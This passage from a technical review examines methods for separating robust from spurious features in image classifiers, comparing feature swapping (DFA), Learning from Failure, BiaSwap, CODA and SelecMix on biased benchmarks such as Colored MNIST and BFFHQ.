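The first term is the average squared difference between the representations of a picture and its copy. It is zero only if g is unaffected by everything that changes between the two, so g cannot depend on style. H is the entropy of the outputs, which is greatest when they spread out evenly. This term prevents g from giving every picture the same representation, and it favours keeping all the content. The result is g(x) = h(c) for some one-to-one function h, so the encoder may mix the content variables together, but it loses none of them and includes no style.

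Von Kügelgen and colleagues checked this on simulated data with five content and five style variables. The learned code explained at least 98% of the variation in content in every setting. It explained at most 7% of the variation in style when all the variables were independent, 37% when there were correlations within content and within style, and 80% when style also depended on content. The 80% is compatible with a perfect split, because content helps to predict style when style depends on it. Similarly, the robust part of a representation can predict the biased feature on a biased dataset even if it contains only robust features.

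The number of outputs also matters. The code held only part of the content, mixed together, when there were too few outputs, and the extra outputs encoded style when there were too many.

The choice of augmentation determines what counts as content. Von Kügelgen and colleagues write that it "implicitly determines the content-style partition", and they urge particular care in medical imaging. They showed this with computer-generated pictures of seven kinds of object, including teapots and hares. Small crops do not change the background colour. After training with these crops alone, the representation recorded the background colour perfectly, but a classifier could identify the object from it only 14% of the time, no better than guessing. When the researchers also distorted the colours, accuracy on the object rose to 100% and the representation lost almost all information about the background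 colour.

In theory, the object should have counted as content even when cropping was the only augmentation, because cropping was not supposed to change it. The researchers suspect that the network used shortcuts, and they list several ways real augmentations depart from the theory's assumptions. For instance, rotating a picture changes an object's position as well as its orientation.

In the bird example, cropping and flipping would leave blue sky in most copies, so the sky would count as content. The theorem requires pairs that show the same bird against different backgrounds. Anyone who can make such pairs already knows that the background may change and has a way to change it without altering the bird. Feature swapping is supposed to create these bias-conflicting pictures, but it only can once robust and biased features have been separated.

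### Several tasks at once

Biased features can also be useful if the same kind of input comes with several different targets. In *Leveraging Task Structures for Improved Identifiability in Neural Network Representations*, Chen, Horwood and colleagues (2023) assume that d hidden factors generate each input, and that a factor may cause the target in one task and be a spurious effect of it in another. In each task, the target y is a weighted sum of the causal factors, and the spurious factors depend on y.

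The method has two stages. The first trains a network with a shared representation and a separate linear output for each task. If at least d tasks have linearly independent weights, the representation must equal Az, where z is the list of true factors and A is an invertible matrix. The representation then captures the right factors, but A may still mix them together.

The second stage undoes the mixing. The causal factors are independent standard Gaussians, which form the round cloud that looks the same after any rotation. A spurious factor instead has a mean that depends on y, and its variance may also differ. When a factor is causal in one task and spurious in another, the cloud changes along that factor's direction, which helps distinguish the factor from the others. With enough such changes across tasks, the factors can be identified except for their order and scale.

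On simulated data with 200 tasks and linear mixing, the average correlation between recovered and true factors was about 99% or higher. With nonlinear mixing and 500 tasks, it ranged from 84% to 98%. In both cases, the method correctly identified the causal factors in every task.

Chen, Horwood and colleagues also predicted 80 properties of 21,263 superconductors. The true factors are unknown, so they measured how well five training runs agreed. Agreement was 98.9% with five factors and 46.3% with forty, and they suggest that at most 10 to 20 of the 80 tasks were independent. High agreement shows that the solution is stable, but all five runs could be wrong in the same way.

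The bird dataset has only one task. A second task, predicting the background, would supply the missing variation, but someone would have to label the background of every picture, and those labels would be bias labels.

### A causal definition of a robust feature

These approaches mostly define robust features by what stays the same. Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, instead ask what would happen to the label if someone changed the picture. They measure how non-spurious a feature Z is by its probability of sufficiency:

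P( Y(Z = z) = y | Z ≠ z, Y ≠ y )

Y(Z = z) is the label a picture would have had if someone had given the feature the value z. The formula gives the probability that adding the feature would produce the label in a picture that has neither. If someone adds a dog's face to a picture without a dog, annotators will label it "dog", but they won't if someone adds grass. The counterpart for redundancy is the probability of necessity, the chance that removing the feature would remove the label. Wang and Jordan look for features that are both sufficient and necessary.

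No dataset contains the same picture with and without the feature, so these probabilities are not directly observable. Wang and Jordan calculate a lower bound on the joint probability of necessity and sufficiency instead:

P(Y = y | do(Z = z)) − P(Y = y | do(Z ≠ z))

Here "do" means setting the feature deliberately, as in an experiment. They can estimate the bound from a single dataset with no environments if the labels depend only on the picture and three further conditions hold:

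- **Pinpointability:** the picture reveals the hidden common cause that makes its pixels correlated, such as its overall design.
- **Positivity:** given that common cause, all values of the pixels used by the representation remain possible.
- **Observability:** every combination of values of those pixels can occur in the data.

Whole photographs do not meet the observability condition. Neighbouring pixels are so closely related that most combinations of pixel values never occur, so we cannot learn from the data how annotators would label them. The guarantee therefore covers only representations that depend on a limited set of pixels.

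This result does not contradict the impossibility proof by Lin and colleagues, because it rests on a different assumption. In both of Lin and colleagues' stories, the label produces one of the features, whereas Wang and Jordan assume that annotators produce the label by looking at the finished picture. Wang and Jordan's assumption is reasonable for many photographs, but it is false for the two-class coloured digits, where the researchers chose the colour to match the label. It may also be false in medicine, where Arjovsky and colleagues mention X-rays whose labels come from a biopsy of the tumour.

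### Factors that are correlated

Some recent work tries to identify correlated factors without environments or labels. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) distinguishes factors that are merely correlated from those tied together exactly. Correlated factors can each still vary, but k exact relationships among d factors leave only d − k that can vary freely. Bird and sky would amount to a single factor if the data had no bias-conflicting examples. If even 0.5% of the examples conflict with the bias, bird and sky are still two factors, although the data contain little evidence about the difference.

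Wang and Jordan show that if factors do not cause one another, the range of values each can take should not depend on the others, even if the factors are correlated. They prove that this property, called independent support, identifies the factors under further conditions. Those conditions are necessary because the transformation by Locatello and colleagues can mix two factors whose values fill a square into two new factors whose values fill the same square.

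*Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) avoids assumptions about how often factors occur together. It distinguishes factors by how they act on the observed data, and proves that several versions of this criterion identify groups of factors, however correlated they are. One version requires, roughly, that different factors affect different pixels. This might hold for a bird and the sky behind it, but a person's age and gender affect many of the same parts of a face, and a digit's shape and colour affect the same pixels.

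According to *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026), labels, side information or an assumption about the structure of the factors' distribution can restore identifiability when factors are dependent.

*Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026) derives a necessary condition for a correct split when attributes are correlated, such as a person's identity and their activity. The codes for the two attributes should be independent given the example's mode, meaning its cluster within one attribute. A method can use this condition to reject some wrong splits, but a split that meets it may still be wrong.

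The table lists what each approach can identify and who has to supply the missing knowledge.

| Added information | Main assumption | What it identifies | Who must supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known environments (IRM) | Robust links are the same everywhere; features mix linearly; environments outnumber biased dimensions | A predictor that uses only robust features | Whoever collected the data and recorded its sources |
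| Time, place or similar (ZIN) | Z adds nothing about the label beyond the robust features, but exposes variation in every biased feature | Robust features, if they are separate inputs or mix linearly | The data collector, and someone who knows how Z relates to the label |
| Pairs of pictures (von Kügelgen and colleagues) | The alteration can change every biased feature and never changes a robust one | All robust features together, as a block | Whoever designs the augmentation and knows what may change |
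| Several tasks (Chen, Horwood and colleagues) | Factors vary enough between causal and spurious roles; targets are linear in the factors | Each factor, except for order and scale, and its role in each task | Whoever measures the additional targets |
| How the labels arose (Wang and Jordan) | Labels depend only on the picture, and the three conditions on its pixels hold | A lower bound on how necessary and sufficient a feature is | Someone who knows how the annotators worked |
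| How factors act on the data (Matthes and colleagues) | Different factors affect the data in separable ways | Groups of factors, but not which group is robust | Someone who knows how the data arise |

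## How feature swapping works and the results in its favour

Disentangled feature augmentation (DFA), the swapping method of Lee and colleagues, needs only pictures and class labels from a single source, with none of the extra information in that table. Instead, it relies on the easy-to-learn assumption, which it exploits using an approach taken from Learning from Failure (LfF).

### Learning from Failure

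Nam and colleagues designed LfF after watching ordinary networks train on Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10. They tracked the loss, a measure of error, separately for bias-aligned and bias-conflicting examples. When colour was the biased feature, the loss on bias-aligned digits soon fell almost to zero, while the loss on bias-conflicting digits rose at first and fell only later. When colour was the target and the digit was the correlated attribute, the two loss curves were nearly identical. A high loss early in training therefore suggests that an example is bias-conflicting, as long as the biased feature is the easier one to learn.

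LfF trains two networks at once on the same pictures. One, the biased network, is meant to rely on the biased feature as much as possible. The other, the debiased network, learns mainly from the examples the biased network gets wrong.

Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, CE = −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The biased network in LfF minimises generalised cross-entropy instead:

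GCE = (1 − p^q)/q, with q between 0 and 1

Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, proposed this loss for data with wrong labels. As q approaches 0, it becomes ordinary cross-entropy. At q = 1 it is 1 − p, which is proportional to the mean absolute error. The gradient, which determines how much each example changes the network, is

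∂GCE/∂θ = p^q · ∂CE/∂θ

where θ stands for the network's weights. Each example has the same effect as under cross-entropy, multiplied by p^q. This factor is close to 1 for examples that the network already gets right with confidence, and close to 0 for those it gets badly wrong. The table shows the effect on the network's score for the correct class when q = 0.7.

| Probability of the correct label (p) | Factor p^0.7 | Effect under cross-entropy (1 − p) | Effect under GCE |
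|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The example with p = 0.01 has ten times the effect of the one with p = 0.9 under cross-entropy, but less than half the effect under GCE. The network fits the bias-aligned examples early, so under GCE they come to dominate its training, and it relies more and more on the biased feature.

Zhang and Sabuncu wanted a network to neglect hard examples because those were often mislabelled. In LfF the hard examples are the valuable ones, and the network that neglects them serves only to find them. The debiased network minimises ordinary cross-entropy, with each example multiplied by a weight:

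W = CE(biased) / [CE(biased) + CE(debiased)]

Suppose the biased network gives "bird" a probability of 0.05 for a bird on grass, and the debiased network gives it 0.5. The losses are 3.00 and 0.69, so W = 3.00/3.69 ≈ 0.81. For a bird in the sky, the probabilities might be 0.99 and 0.7. The losses are 0.01 and 0.36, so W ≈ 0.03, and the bird on grass gets about 30 times as much weight.

LfF would also give a high weight to a truck mislabelled "bird", because the biased network's prediction would not match the label there either. It cannot distinguish label errors from bias-conflicting examples.

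When 0.5% of the training images were bias-conflicting, LfF raised accuracy on unbiased test data from 35.3% to 63.4% on Colored MNIST and from 17.9% to 31.7% on one version of Corrupted CIFAR-10. It did slightly better than Group DRO (59.7% and 29.3%), which uses bias labels to minimise the error of the worst-performing group. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which hair colour is correlated with gender, LfF raised accuracy on bias-conflicting faces from 52.5% to 81.2%, compared with 83.4% for Group DRO.

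These gains depended on the biased network doing badly on bias-conflicting images. On Colored MNIST with 1% bias-conflicting images, LfF reached 74.0% using a biased network trained with GCE, which was close to random guessing on those images. When Nam and colleagues trained the biased network with ordinary cross-entropy instead, the debiased network reached only 49.9%, no better than standard training (50.3%). A network trained with cross-entropy learns something about shape as well as colour, and it classified about half of the bias-conflicting digits correctly, so its mistakes were a poor guide to which digits were bias-conflicting.

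Nam and colleagues acknowledge that LfF still requires some human knowledge, but a person only has to judge whether the bias in a dataset is easy to learn, which takes little effort. The proofs above show why some knowledge of this kind is necessary. LfF also needs bias-conflicting examples in the training data. *BiasEdit* (2026) reports that without them, earlier debiasing methods often do worse than random guessing on bias-conflicting test pictures.

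### Variety and repetition

Lee and colleagues argue that LfF has too few examples to work with. A network that learns mostly from a few hundred bias-conflicting pictures may memorise them instead of learning what a digit looks like. They tested this by varying two things: how many different bias-conflicting images were available, and how often the network saw one. Each training step used a batch of 256 images, of which either 2 or 128 were bias-conflicting. These are the accuracies on unbiased test data:

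| Available bias-conflicting images | Bias-conflicting images per batch | Colored MNIST | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few (from the 1% dataset) | 2 | 49.9% | 24.0% |
| Few (from the 1% dataset) | 128 | 67.2% | 33.1% |
| Many (from the 5% dataset) | 2 | 78.0% | 36.7% |
| Many (from the 5% dataset) | 128 | 83.8% | 47.0% |

On Colored MNIST, training with rare but varied examples gave 77.97% accuracy, against 67.19% with frequent but repetitive ones. The repetitive set had 491 images, with 128 in each batch, so each image came up about once every four batches. The varied set had 2,449 images, with 2 in each batch, so each came up about once every 1,200. Accuracy with the varied set differed a lot between the three runs (a standard deviation of 6 points), but varied examples also did better on Corrupted CIFAR-10.

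The experiment is good evidence that variety matters, but the added variety came from real bias-conflicting images, and the researchers knew which images those were. A swapping method has to produce its own, and their quality is limited by how well it separates robust from biased features.

### The algorithm step by step

DFA gets its variety from the bias-aligned examples. The 1% version of Colored MNIST has only 491 bias-conflicting digits but 54,509 bias-aligned ones, in varied handwriting. If their shapes could be combined with other colours, they would provide plenty of bias-conflicting examples.

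Two encoders process each picture x. One produces the robust part of the code, z_i = E_i(x), where i stands for "intrinsic", and the other produces the biased part, z_b = E_b(x). Two linear classifiers, C_i and C_b, each predict the label y from the full code z = [z_i; z_b].

During training, a classifier's error normally passes back to every component that contributed to its input, so that each can adjust. Lee and colleagues stop the error of C_i from reaching E_b and the error of C_b from reaching E_i, so each encoder adapts to only one classifier.

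The splitting loss treats the two classifiers like the two networks in LfF:

L_dis = W(z)·CE(C_i(z), y) + λ_dis·GCE(C_b(z), y)

C_b and its encoder learn mostly from easy examples, and so mostly from the biased feature if the easy-to-learn assumption holds. C_i and its encoder learn mostly from examples that C_b gets wrong. λ_dis sets the balance between the two terms.

After 10,000 training steps, swapping begins. In each batch, the method shuffles the biased parts at random among the pictures, so that each robust part z_i is joined to the biased part z̃_b of some other picture. The new code is z_swap = [z_i; z̃_b], and it has its own loss:

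L_swap = W(z)·CE(C_i(z_swap), y) + λ_b·GCE(C_b(z_swap), ỹ)

Here y is the label of the picture that supplied the robust part, and ỹ is the label of the picture that supplied the biased part. The total loss is L_dis + λ_swap·L_swap.

Consider a batch of four digits in a dataset where most zeros are red, most ones are blue and most twos are green. The batch has one bias-conflicting image, a blue zero. One possible shuffle gives these codes:

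| Robust part from | Biased part from | New code represents | Correct answer for C_i | Correct answer for C_b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red 0 | blue 1 | blue 0 | 0 | 1 |
| blue 1 | green 2 | green 1 | 1 | 2 |
| green 2 | blue 0 | blue 2 | 2 | 0 |
| blue 0 | red 0 | red 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three of the four new codes are bias-conflicting, although the original bias-conflicting image has become an ordinary red zero in the last row. A random shuffle makes about 90% of codes bias-conflicting when there are ten equally common classes, and about half when there are two, as in BFFHQ.

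In the first row, if C_i still relies on colour, it gives "0" a probability of perhaps 0.05 because the image is blue, for a loss of 3.0. If it relies on shape, it might give "0" a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.1. Training therefore pushes C_i away from colour. The weight W may be only 0.03, because it comes from the original red zero, which is bias-aligned. But when 1% of images are bias-conflicting, there are 99 such codes for every bias-conflicting original, and their combined weight is about 3, against 0.8 for the one original.

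All this assumes that z_i contains only shape. If E_i has also recorded some of the redness, the new code contains blue in its biased part and traces of red in its robust part, and the red still predicts the answer "0". The swap discourages C_i from using z_b, but not from using colour that has leaked into z_i. Blocking the gradients does not prevent leakage either, because E_i receives the whole picture. Only the weights W counteract it, and they depend on the easy-to-learn assumption. Lee and colleagues explain in an appendix how the design "guarantees" disentanglement, but they give reasons to expect a good split, not a proof.

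### Results on the benchmarks

Lee and colleagues compared DFA with standard training and LfF, averaging three runs of each. Accuracy on BFFHQ is for bias-conflicting faces only, and accuracy on the other datasets is for unbiased test sets.

| Dataset | Bias-conflicting share | Standard training | LfF | DFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.5% | 35.2% | 52.5% | 65.2% |
| | 1% | 52.1% | 61.9% | 81.7% |
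| | 2% | 65.9% | 71.0% | 84.8% |
| | 5% | 82.2% | 80.6% | 89.7% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 23.1% | 28.6% | 30.0% |
| | 1% | 25.8% | 33.1% | 36.5% |
| | 2% | 30.1% | 39.9% | 41.8% |
| | 5% | 39.4% | 50.3% | 51.1% |
| BFFHQ | 0.5% | 56.9% | 62.2% | 63.9% |

DFA came first in every row. It led LfF by 9 to 20 points on Colored MNIST, but by only 1 to 3 points on Corrupted CIFAR-10 and under 2 on BFFHQ. Some of the small leads are within the variation between runs, but they all favour DFA. DFA also led by 0.5 to 3.2 points in all eight comparisons on the two versions of Corrupted CIFAR-10 that Nam and colleagues built.

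DFA's large lead over LfF on Colored MNIST may partly reflect how LfF was run. Nam and colleagues reported 63.4% and 74.0% for LfF at 0.5% and 1%, more than 10 points above the figures in this table. Standard training scored about the same in both papers, so an easier dataset probably doesn't explain the difference. Compared with those higher figures, DFA leads by 2 points at 0.5% and 8 points at 1%.

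ReBias, which is designed for colour and texture biases, beat DFA on Colored MNIST (87.4% at 1%) but did worse than DFA on Corrupted CIFAR-10 and BFFHQ. Its built-in assumption about the type of bias helped more than feature swapping only where that assumption was correct.

The researchers measured what swapping contributed with an ablation, adding the components one at a time. One of the datasets was BAR, a collection by Nam and colleagues of photographs of six actions, mostly in their typical places, such as climbing on rock walls. Bias-conflicting images made up 0.5% of BFFHQ and 1% of the other datasets.

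| Training | Colored MNIST | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | BAR | BFFHQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 52.1% | 25.8% | 35.3% | 56.9% |
| Split, no swapping | 74.0% | 27.7% | 51.8% | 59.4% |
| Split, swapping from the start | 72.3% | 32.8% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Split, swapping after 10,000 steps | 81.7% | 36.5% | 52.3% | 63.9% |

The split and the weights, without any swapping, produced 22 of the 30 points of improvement on Colored MNIST and nearly all of the improvement on BAR. Swapping mattered more on Corrupted CIFAR-10, where it added 9 of the 11 points, and on BFFHQ, where it added 4.5 of the 7.

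Compared with no swapping, swapping from the start lowered accuracy by just under 2 points on Colored MNIST and BAR, though the drop on Colored MNIST was smaller than the variation between runs. It raised accuracy on the other two datasets. Delayed swapping beat immediate swapping on all four datasets, by 2 to 9 points. Lee and colleagues explain that early codes are still mixed, so swapping them adds noise. However, the delay is a fixed number of steps, and the algorithm does not check whether the split has succeeded by then.

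### Does the classifier ignore the biased part?

If the split has worked, C_i should be about as accurate with another picture's biased part as with its own. Lee and colleagues tested this on trained models. Swapping the biased parts changed accuracy from 76.1% to 71.4% on Colored MNIST, from 35.6% to 35.1% on Corrupted CIFAR-10 and from 57.4% to 58.4% on BFFHQ. These small changes suggest that C_i had mostly stopped using the biased part.

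On BAR, accuracy fell from 65.2% to 39.0%. The classifier meant to rely on the action evidently depended on information from z_b, which may have held the place, parts of the action or both. Swapped codes for BAR would then often be misleading, which might explain why swapping helped so little there. Even a good result on this test would not show that z_i is free of the biased feature, for the reason given above.

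Lee and colleagues also trained a separate network to turn codes back into pictures. Swapping the biased parts of the codes changed the colours of digits but not their shapes, and changed the apparent gender of faces while mostly keeping their age. The pictures are encouraging, but there are only a few of them, and the researchers note that they can be blurry.

### Swapping in the picture itself

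BiaSwap, by Kim and colleagues, creates new images instead of new codes. A biased classifier, trained with GCE, first sorts the training images. Each image gets a score:

score = | correct − confidence |

"Correct" is 1 if the classifier is right and 0 otherwise, and "confidence" is the highest probability it gives to any class. At 95% confidence, a right answer scores 0.05 and a wrong answer scores 0.95. BiaSwap treats images with above-average scores as bias-conflicting.

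It then trains an autoencoder that represents each image by a content code and a style code. To make the style code represent the biased feature, the training compares small patches of the images, mostly from regions the biased classifier relied on. The autoencoder combines the content of a bias-aligned image with the style of a bias-conflicting one. In one example, a smiling young woman with sunglasses becomes a young man who still has the smile and the sunglasses. The method then trains an ordinary classifier on the original and new images together.

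The sorting, which assumes that bias is easy to learn, was much more precise on some datasets than on others. With 1% bias-conflicting images, average precision over the two groups was 97.5% on Colored MNIST (where the bias is colour), 60.7% on Corrupted CIFAR-10 and 65.5% on BFFHQ (where the bias is gender). These averages are inflated, because almost any sorting is at least 99% precise for the much larger bias-aligned group. They imply that about 95% of the images marked as bias-conflicting on Colored MNIST really were, but only about 22% on Corrupted CIFAR-10 and 31% on BFFHQ.

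BiaSwap nevertheless improved accuracy over both standard training and LfF. At the same 1%, it reached 83.7% on Colored MNIST, compared with 48.8% for standard training and 70.1% for LfF, and 32.5% on Corrupted CIFAR-10, compared with 24.5% and 29.3% respectively. On bias-conflicting faces it reached 58.9%, compared with 51.0% for standard training and 55.6% for LfF.

BiaSwap's advantage over LfF was greatest on bias-aligned faces, where it classified 99.1% correctly, compared with 59.9% for LfF and 98.6% for standard training. Kim and colleagues suspect that LfF gives bias-aligned images too little weight to learn them properly. Adding new images can reduce a correlation without this loss of accuracy. However, Kim and colleagues admit that translating the bias perfectly is difficult when a dataset has a complex combination of biases or few images.

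### Later relatives

Researchers have since applied the idea to other kinds of data and added other sources of information. *EMO-Debias* (2025) includes DFA in a comparison of methods for reducing gender bias in speech emotion recognition. *BiasEdit* detects which attributes correlate with the labels and then edits the images, so it can create bias-conflicting images even if the training set has none.

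*CODA* (Ou and Zhang, 2024) uses recorded bias labels. One encoder produces a code from which a "decoy" classifier can predict the recorded attribute, such as colour, and a penalty limits how much else the code can hold. A second encoder supplies whatever else a decoder needs to rebuild the picture. Recombining the two codes gives new pictures, and a final classifier learns to give the same answer for every recoloured version of a digit.

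The main test used two-class coloured digits with a quarter of the labels deliberately flipped. Accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of label and colour was 2.1% with standard training, 50.9% with LfF and 71.7% with CODA. The flipped labels limit a classifier that relies on digit shape to about 75%. They probably also lowered LfF's score, for the reason given earlier. On CelebA, CODA raised worst-group accuracy from 47.8% to 83.7%.

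Much of the improvement comes from the bias labels. Using them to sample all four groups equally often gave 71.6% on the digits and 83.4% on CelebA, almost the same as CODA. Combining equal sampling with CODA gave 72.1% and 86.6%. Ou and Zhang acknowledge that recording the attributes may be expensive. They also cite earlier work that found methods trained without bias labels often still use them to choose settings, and perform much worse without them.

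*Towards Minimal Causal Representations for Human Multimodal Language Understanding* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMIB, a method for judging a speaker's sentiment from the words, voice and face in a video clip. CaMIB calculates a number c between 0 and 1 for each element of the clip's code, then assigns the fraction c of that element to a "causal" part and the rest to a "shortcut" part. It adds the causal part of one clip to the shortcut parts of randomly chosen others, and trains the model to predict the first clip's label from the sum.

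On a version of a standard sentiment dataset with a shifted test set, CaMIB correctly classified 82.8% of clips as negative or non-negative, compared with 81.2% for the best rival. Accuracy fell when the researchers left out the recombination. But CaMIB also trains the model to be completely uncertain about the label when it has only the shortcut part. This requirement makes sense for irrelevant noise, but biased features predict the label in the training data, so it does not train the model to put them in the shortcut part. Removing the requirement made the least difference of all Jiang and colleagues' ablations, and they suggest that the shortcut part had little information about the label to begin with. The improvement may therefore come partly from resistance to noise.

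### Swapping when two stories fit the data

The benchmark results do not show whether swapping can be used to identify which feature is biased. The two stories by Lin and colleagues test this, because both produce the same pooled data, in which shape matches the label 75% of the time and colour matches it 85% of the time.

Suppose that a method has separated shape from colour perfectly and treats colour as the biased feature. It keeps each example's shape and label, and takes the colour from a random example. If the two classes are equally common, colour now matches the label half the time:

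| What matches the label | Original data, either story | After shuffling colour, either story |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.6375 | 0.375 |
| Shape only | 0.1125 | 0.375 |
| Colour only | 0.2125 | 0.125 |
| Neither | 0.0375 | 0.125 |

A classifier trained on the shuffled data will follow the shape. If it trains on the original data too, the outcome depends on how much the swapped examples count. Following shape is the better rule only if a swapped example has more than 0.4 times the weight of an original one, leaving aside W. In a new environment where the spurious feature matches the label only 10% of the time, the results would be as follows:

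| Feature shuffled | Rule the classifier learns | Accuracy if shape is the cause | Accuracy if colour is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Follow the shape | 75% | 10% |
| Shape | Follow the colour | 10% | 85% |

The same perfectly clean swap fixes the classifier in one story and ruins it in the other, and the researcher cannot tell from the swapped data which story is true. The method computes the swapped data from the original data and some random numbers. Both have the same distribution in the two stories, so the swapped data do too. The weights in LfF and the scores in BiaSwap also have the same distribution in both stories.

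The order in which the network learns features determines which one DFA shuffles. If the network learns colour first in both stories, DFA will shuffle colour in both. On MCOLOR, the digits whose labels depend on colour, this would reduce test accuracy from 80% to about 10%. This drop is a prediction from the argument, not an experimental result, and real networks may not follow it exactly. In Lin and colleagues' experiments with digits, EIIL came close to this pattern but LfF did not.

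Swapping does help with a different problem, the scarcity of examples. If a researcher already knows that colour is the biased feature, 491 bias-conflicting digits are still too few to show every style of handwriting, and recolouring the other 54,509 could make up for that. Ou and Zhang were in this position with CODA. Its training digits had the same rates as the two stories, 75% for shape and 85% for colour, and CODA learned to follow shape because they had supplied each digit's colour as the attribute to remove. If they had supplied its shape class instead, the same procedure should have learned to follow colour.

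## Swapping compared with mixing and resampling

SelecMix creates bias-conflicting examples by blending pairs of images, without the split representation that swapping needs. If blending works at least as well, the gains credited to swapping may not require disentanglement. Both methods might help mainly by giving the few real bias-conflicting examples more influence on training, which plain resampling can also do.

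### How SelecMix blends images

Ordinary mixup replaces each training image with a weighted average of two random images, pixel by pixel, and averages their labels in the same proportions. Hwang and colleagues instead blend "contradicting pairs", which come in two types:

- **Same label, different biased features**, such as a red zero and a blue zero.
- **Different labels, similar biased features**, such as a red zero and a red three.

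If each digit has its own usual colour, at least one image in every such pair is bias-conflicting. Red and blue cannot both be the usual colour for zeros, and red cannot be the usual colour for both zeros and threes.

SelecMix has no bias labels, so it trains an auxiliary network to judge which images have similar biased features. The network turns each image i into a list of numbers zᵢ, and training pulls images with the same label closer together. The closeness of images i and k, relative to the rest of the batch, is

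pᵢₖ = exp(zᵢ·zₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zᵢ·zⱼ/τ)

where j runs over all the other images in the batch, and the constant τ, set to 0.2, controls how sharply p responds to similarity. The standard loss is the average of −log pᵢₖ over pairs with the same label. Early in training, images cluster by colour, because colour is easy to learn. Later, the shared label draws red and blue zeros together, and the clusters become a worse guide to colour.

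Hwang and colleagues slow this down by multiplying each term by pᵢₖ^q, with q = 0.7. This applies the idea behind LfF's generalised cross-entropy to pairs. Two red zeros are already close, so they keep attracting each other, while a red zero and a blue zero are far apart and attract each other only weakly.

The debiased network trains at the same time. For each batch, SelecMix does the following:

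1. Choose one of the two types of pair at random.
2. For each image, called the query, find a partner in the batch. This is either the least similar image with the same label or the most similar image with a different label.
3. Draw a number λ evenly between 0 and 1, and replace it with 1 − λ if that is smaller. Blend the images, giving the query weight λ and the partner weight 1 − λ.
4. Give the blend the partner's label.

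The query's weight in the blend averages 0.25 and never exceeds 0.5. If the query is a red zero and the other image is a red three, the blend is red, looks mostly like a three and is labelled "three", so predicting its label from colour would give the wrong answer.

Hwang and colleagues describe this as adding bias-aligned images, as noise, to bias-conflicting ones. They acknowledge that it also implicitly gives the existing bias-conflicting images more weight. This effect could be large. If 1% of images are bias-conflicting, a batch of 256 coloured digits contains two or three of them, and about a fifth of queries would have a suitable bias-conflicting partner in the batch. If the auxiliary network always found that partner, about 20% of partners would be bias-conflicting, compared with 1% of the original data.

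### Results against DFA

Hwang and colleagues ran the earlier methods again alongside SelecMix. As before, accuracy on BFFHQ is for bias-conflicting faces only.

| Dataset | Bias-conflicting share | Standard training | Random mixup | LfF | DFA | SelecMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.5% | 35.71% | 36.90% | 63.86% | 67.37% | 70.47% |
| | 5% | 82.12% | 76.28% | 89.42% | 89.86% | 91.56% |
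| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 23.26% | 23.53% | 29.36% | 30.04% | 38.14% |
| | 5% | 41.98% | 43.41% | 50.95% | 49.23% | 54.00% |
| BFFHQ | 0.5% | 56.20% | 52.80% | 65.60% | 61.60% | 71.60% |

When 0.5% of the training samples were bias-conflicting, SelecMix led DFA by 3 points on Colored MNIST, 8 on Corrupted CIFAR-10 and 10 on BFFHQ. Hwang and colleagues attribute the smaller lead on Colored MNIST to disentanglement being easier on coloured digits.

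The rerun also strengthens the suspicion that DFA originally beat LfF, which only reweights examples, largely because the LfF run was weak. On Colored MNIST with 1% bias-conflicting images, DFA's lead shrank from almost 20 points to less than 2 (80.20% against 78.64% for LfF), and on BFFHQ DFA was 4 points behind.

All these figures are somewhat optimistic. The benchmarks have no unbiased validation set, so Hwang and colleagues followed earlier work and reported each method's best test accuracy. They also left the rival methods at their default settings.

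A further test used four combinations of target and bias on UTKFace, a collection of face photographs. DFA did worse than standard training on all four, by 4 to 8 points. SelecMix, which avoids the split, mainly prevented this loss. It beat standard training by 2.9 points when the target was gender and the bias was age, but by less than 1 point on the other three.

Because label errors can be mistaken for bias-conflicting images, Hwang and colleagues also assigned random labels to between 0.5% and 5% of the training examples in the two synthetic datasets with 1% bias-conflicting images. At 5%, wrong labels outnumber bias-conflicting images by more than four to one. SelecMix remained more accurate than the other methods, which they tentatively attribute to mixup's general robustness.

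### Whether DFA separated age from gender

Lee and colleagues measured how accurately DFA's biased classifier, C_b, predicted the biased feature. Its accuracy was 98.1% for digit colour and 74.2% for the type of image damage, with chance at about 10% for both. For the gender of faces, its accuracy was 49.0%, with chance at 50%. Hwang and colleagues got 46.2% for gender in their rerun.

C_b can output only "young" or "old", so "young" must count as "woman" and "old" as "man", the pairing in the training data. Both papers describe a BFFHQ test set that contains only young men and old women, so each output is correct for either age or gender, but never both. A classifier that relied on gender would score close to 100% on gender, and one that relied on age would score close to 0% on gender.

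C_b therefore followed gender on 49.0% of the faces and age on the other 51.0%. The robust classifier, C_i, predicted age correctly on 57.4%, so it followed gender on the remaining 42.6%. The "biased" and "robust" classifiers differed by only about 6 percentage points in how often they followed gender.

This conclusion is an inference from the two papers' figures, and neither paper draws it. Lee and colleagues do not separately state which test set they used for this measurement, but a classifier that followed gender would score close to 100% on a balanced test set too, so C_b evidently did not follow gender, whichever test set they used.

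The biased part of the code, z_b, may still contain gender information, because a classifier that gave age and gender equal weight would also score about 50% on these faces. In Lee and colleagues' reconstructed pictures, swapping z_b changed the apparent gender, which suggests that z_b does contain this information. Most likely z_b mixes gender with age, in which case swapping it would also change some of the evidence about age while keeping the old age label.

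DFA still beat standard training on BFFHQ by 7 points in the original paper and by 5 in the rerun. If the split was this poor, much of that gain probably came from something other than clean swaps. The extra weight on difficult examples may have helped, and random changes to z_b may have acted as noise that discouraged C_i from using z_b.

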